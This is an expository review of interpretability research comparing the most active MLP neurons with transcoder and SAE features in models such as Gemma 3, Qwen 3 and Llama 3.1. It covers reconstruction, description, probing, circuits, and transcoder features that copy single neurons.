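Sparse weight decomposition and parameter decomposition keep a layer's neurons but use pieces of its weights as their units. A simpler method uses the neurons themselves, keeping the most active ones on each token and setting the rest to zero. This takes almost no training. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that a layer's most active neurons match or beat transcoders on several measures, which is surprising because neurons are polysemantic. They also find that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons.

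### Two units in one gated neuron

A transcoder feature reads along one direction and writes along another. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, w_gate and w_up, and its activation is σ(g)·u, with g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly g·u. It then rises fastest along

u·w_gate + g·w_up

If g and u are both 3, this is 3(w_up + w_gate). If g is 3 and u is −3, it is 3(w_up − w_gate). A strongly positive activation therefore responds to the direction w_up + w_gate. A strongly negative one responds to w_gate − w_up, with the sign reversed because moving along w_up − w_gate brings the activation back towards zero. The positive unit writes along the neuron's column of W_down, and the negative unit writes in the opposite direction.

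This works only if g and u are similar in size. With g = 6 and u = 1, the direction would be 6w_up + w_gate, which is mostly w_up. In 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. Strong activations rarely had a negative g, and u was positive about as often as it was negative.

Most activations are close to zero, where the argument doesn't apply, so Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only the k largest in absolute value. They recommend a k of about 64. A single fixed threshold would not suit every layer because activations in Qwen 3 grow about tenfold from the early to the late layers.

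### What the linear correction does

Let y be the layer's output with only the k strongest neurons active. Used directly, y is a bad replacement. On Gemma 3 4B its FVU was above 1, worse than always returning the average output, and its KL divergence was high. Ameisen and colleagues had likewise found thresholded neurons worse than transcoders on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that part of the problem on Gemma 3 is a normalisation step after the MLP layer, and they add a trained correction:

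ŷ = W_recon·y + b

W_recon starts as the identity matrix. Since y is a weighted sum of the neurons' writing directions, the correction multiplies each of those directions by W_recon. It can rotate and stretch them to make up for what the missing neurons usually contribute, but it can't change which neurons are active or how strongly. On Gemma 3 4B, the matrix has 6.6 million parameters per layer, about 1/200 as many as a transcoder with 262,144 features.

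With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a higher FVU across models. Adding a further linear map from the layer's input, as in a skip transcoder, reduced the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. In the cross-model comparison, the map brought the FVU below that of the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour.

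The comparison is biased in the neurons' favour, though, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence, whereas the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct the layer's output. Work on end-to-end SAEs showed that training on KL divergence can improve predictions while worsening reconstruction. Removing this advantage would require giving each transcoder the same correction and training it in the same way. For now, the result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer carry most of what the model's predictions depend on, but not that they carry more of it than transcoder features do.

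### Can the strongest neurons be described?

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asking which unit a new passage activates. When all passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, neurons did about as well as features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of transcoders for Gemma. When the passages came from the whole range, neurons did noticeably worse.

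The test on the whole range seems more relevant for a replacement. With 64 of 20,480 units active on each token, an average unit is active on about 31,000 tokens in a sample of 10 million, and the ten strongest examples are a tiny part of that. In a transcoder with 262,144 features and an L0 of 47, an average feature is active on only about 1,800. A description based on a neuron's strongest examples can therefore be accurate for those examples and still fail on most of the tokens where the replacement uses the neuron.

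*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with different tests. It tested neurons with SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. One author also tried to interpret 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Units | Description score | Probing accuracy | Variance explained | Interpretable units (of 50) |
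|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.699 | 15 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.637 | 27 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 14 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.160 | 18 |
| Neurons of a random model | 0.679 | 0.798 | 1.000 | – |

Keeping only the ten most active neurons brings the description score close to the transcoder's. But it also removes information, and probing accuracy drops below that of a model with random weights. The transcoder had the largest number of interpretable units, but most of its lead came from superficial features, which respond to details such as a particular word or punctuation mark (16, against 9 for the thresholded neurons). The counts for features that respond to broader concepts were 11 and 9. With one rater and 50 units of each kind, differences of this size could be partly chance.

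Neurons did better when Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger probing test, with 113 yes-or-no tasks on topics such as sentiment, code and toxicity. The score was the AUC, the probability that a unit ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best single neuron beat the best single dictionary feature on average in all nine comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, neurons averaged 0.877 and features 0.849, with neurons ahead on 70 tasks, behind on 18 and about level on the rest. However, one results table's caption describes the neurons as dense, so weak activations may have contributed to the scores, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter a lot.

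Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at detecting bigrams, pairs of consecutive words such as "social security" or "prime factors". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 bigrams in the first six layers, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words in the right place. On Gemma 3 4B, a single neuron reached an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and a single transcoder feature reached 0.96 to 0.99. Eight neurons together reached at least 0.98.

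A high AUC doesn't prove that a unit represents the bigram, so they also looked at the passage that activated each chosen unit most strongly. That passage contained the target bigram for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons. The neurons evidently carry the information jointly, with no single neuron representing "social security".

The match rate also depends on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, it was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder, and 0.6% for neurons. Neurons may do better in larger models. The rate was 20.1% for the routed-expert neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 90,000 such neurons in each layer.

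### Circuits made of neurons

Thresholding by activation keeps the most active neurons, which may not be the ones that matter for a given answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead choose neurons by their estimated effect on the output. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the circuit of chosen neurons on 40 new pairs while fixing every other neuron at its average activation.

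The ranking method, RelP, multiplies each neuron's change in activation between the two sentences of a pair by the output's gradient with respect to that neuron. When computing this gradient, it treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and the curved part of the activation function as constants. This still leaves a product of two numbers in each gated neuron. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradients at these products so that the contributions add up to the product itself.

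About 200 of the model's 459,000 neurons were enough to produce almost the whole difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, and holding only those neurons fixed removed almost all of it. The circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features and about 100 times smaller than those built from the residual coordinates of the MLP layer's output. Earlier studies had used these coordinates as their "neuron" baseline, although no activation function acts on them separately.

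Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

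This is good evidence that single neurons can have a recognisable role in a computation. It is weaker evidence that neurons can replace transcoders, because the numerical comparison used SAEs, mainly on one simple grammatical task. The removed neurons were also fixed at their averages, and Drori found that this kind of test could pass misleading circuits in weight-sparse models. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

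Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoders in attribution graphs using the replacement score. This is the share of the influence on the output that passes through described units rather than error nodes. Between about 10 and 100 units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than thresholded neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. This fits the FVU results, because whatever the units fail to reconstruct ends up in the error nodes. Keeping all neurons gives a score of 1, but the graph is then no longer sparse.

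Neuron graphs can still be useful even with a lower score. Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to study signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B's replies when users repeatedly reject its answers to impossible puzzles. Claude Haiku picked 41 neurons from the graph that seemed related to emotion. Reversing these neurons' outputs, at four times the strength, lowered the share of conversations rated as clearly distressed from 66% to 31% without changing scores on two standard benchmarks. Repeating the edit with 41 other neurons from the graph would show how much the selection mattered.

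### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared attribution graphs made from neurons with graphs made from transcoders, and many of the nodes seemed to be the same. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector has a high cosine similarity with a neuron's reading direction and its decoder vector has a high cosine similarity with the same neuron's writing direction. In most transcoders, these features form a separate cluster that can be identified with a similarity threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not accidental, although a similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the vectors.

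The table shows the percentage of neuron features in 13 public transcoders at a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the first and second half of each model's layers. "Low" and "high" refer to the L0 of the Gemma Scope versions.

| Transcoder | All features, first half | All features, second half | Active features, first half | Active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, low | 2.1 | 3.6 | 27 | 48 |
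| Gemma 3 1B, high | 4.9 | 6.7 | 46 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 4B, low | 2.6 | 7.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 4B, high | 6.7 | 11.2 | 41 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 12B, low | 2.5 | 10.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B, low | 3.9 | 17.7 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5.5 | 7.1 | 39 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.6 | 7.9 | 42 | 52 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5 | 9.4 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 31.1 | 24 | 34 |
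| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 7.2 | 10 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23.9 | 21.7 | 43 | 35 |

Neuron features are a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of the active features, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. They make up over half of the active features in the later layers of seven of the 13 transcoders. This share usually rises with depth, though it falls in Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

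Neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger Gemma 3 models because those models have more neurons, while all these transcoders have 262,144 features. If every neuron had exactly one feature for each sign, neuron features would make up 5.3%, 7.8%, 11.7% and 16.4% of the dictionaries for the four model sizes. The actual figures for the low versions are 3.6%, 7.2%, 10.7% and 17.7%.

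Ye and colleagues had found little overlap between neurons and transcoder features. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 3.2% of the transcoder's decoder vectors had a similarity above 0.9 with a neuron's writing direction, and for 66% the best match was below 0.3. Their threshold was stricter, and they counted every feature once, however often it was active. They also found 23 of 50 neurons with a match interpretable, compared with 9 of 50 without one. A transcoder may therefore be useful for choosing which neurons to interpret.

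The copies are not exact. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron when 32 neurons were active per token. The feature might be inactive when the neuron's activations are weaker and less consistent, which would make it easier to describe. Simply raising the neuron's threshold might have a similar effect.

### Which features reappear after retraining?

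If a feature reflects something in the layer, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features with a close match in the other transcoder, using the same threshold of 0.7. With 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and 48% of those were neuron features.

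The results are quite different for JumpReLU transcoders, the type used in Gemma Scope. In a transcoder with 262,144 features, about 67,000 reappeared and only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 80% of the stable features had no matching neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these features are. Their claim that most stable features are neuron features holds for most of their TopK transcoders, but not for transcoders in general.

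Even in the TopK case, instability may be partly an artefact of training. The encoder vectors of features that don't match a neuron had a median similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while those of features that do match one had moved almost completely away from theirs. Two features that respond to the same text can look unrelated if each still points partly in its random starting direction. Comparing when the features are active would be fairer than comparing their weights.

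Initialization can also lead a transcoder to learn features that resemble neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors to the neurons' reading directions, the share of features with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. With 32 active features, this transcoder had a slightly higher FVU than an ordinary one (0.209 against 0.195) but a lower KL divergence (1.16 against 1.29). Very different sets of features can therefore reconstruct the layer almost equally well, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to which set is right.

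### Where the Jacobian agreement comes from

A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one term per active feature, so one can calculate the parts from neuron features and from other features separately. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity to the MLP layer's Jacobian was about 0.3 for all features, about 0.3 for neuron features alone and about 0.05 for the rest. The same pattern held in the late layers of six Gemma Scope transcoders, except the last few.

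The number of active features limits the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also calculated the highest similarity possible at that rank. An equal number of thresholded neurons, which face the same limit, reached most of that maximum and scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers. At least that much of the transcoders' shortfall therefore comes from their features rather than the rank limit.

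Neurons have a built-in advantage on this test because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. The k strongest neurons therefore supply k of its terms exactly. A feature that copies a neuron shares some of this advantage. Olah pointed out that a feature that captured a concept without the side effects of superposition would score lower. The result is strong evidence that neuron features respond to small changes the way the layer does, but weaker evidence that the other features are wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions.

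### Why earlier studies preferred transcoders

Several earlier comparisons favoured learned features. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the top units in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small and tested the model on the greater-than task. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than neurons, and many more neurons were needed to reach the same performance. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier results in which SAE features were much easier to describe than neurons, even when the comparison included only the most active neurons.

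The newer studies mostly changed the method rather than refuting these results. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked neurons by the variance of their activations, whereas RelP measures their effect on the answer. GPT-2's neurons are also not gated, so splitting them by sign would not have helped much. Without a linear correction, Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same poor replacement as Ameisen and colleagues. Their finding that neurons are as easy to describe as features holds only for the strongest activations.

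Transcoders still have an advantage in early layers, where neuron features are usually less common, and for specific concepts that are individually rare, such as bigrams. They can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". One TopK transcoder had features active only on "red". Weighted sums of four neurons' writing directions approximated these features' decoder vectors well. The Gemma Scope transcoder, however, copied the three neurons, including the one that mixes "red" with "transparent".

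A method that takes less compute might also separate such meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 50 neurons at random from the same layer and used k-means to group each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons were active with it. A language model could tell these groups apart 93.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for groups based on an ordinary transcoder's features.

Arora and colleagues want every new kind of learned dictionary to be compared with neurons, and the same comparison would apply equally to transforms, experts and weight components. It should use sign-split neurons with a sensible threshold, because untreated neurons are too easy to beat. It should then test whether the learned design finds structure that the layer's most strongly active neurons do not show. A unit that matches no neuron would count as such structure if it reappears after retraining and if changing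 it in the original model has the effect its description predicts. The roughly 54,000 stable JumpReLU features without a matching neuron are candidates, but nobody has yet tested what they do.
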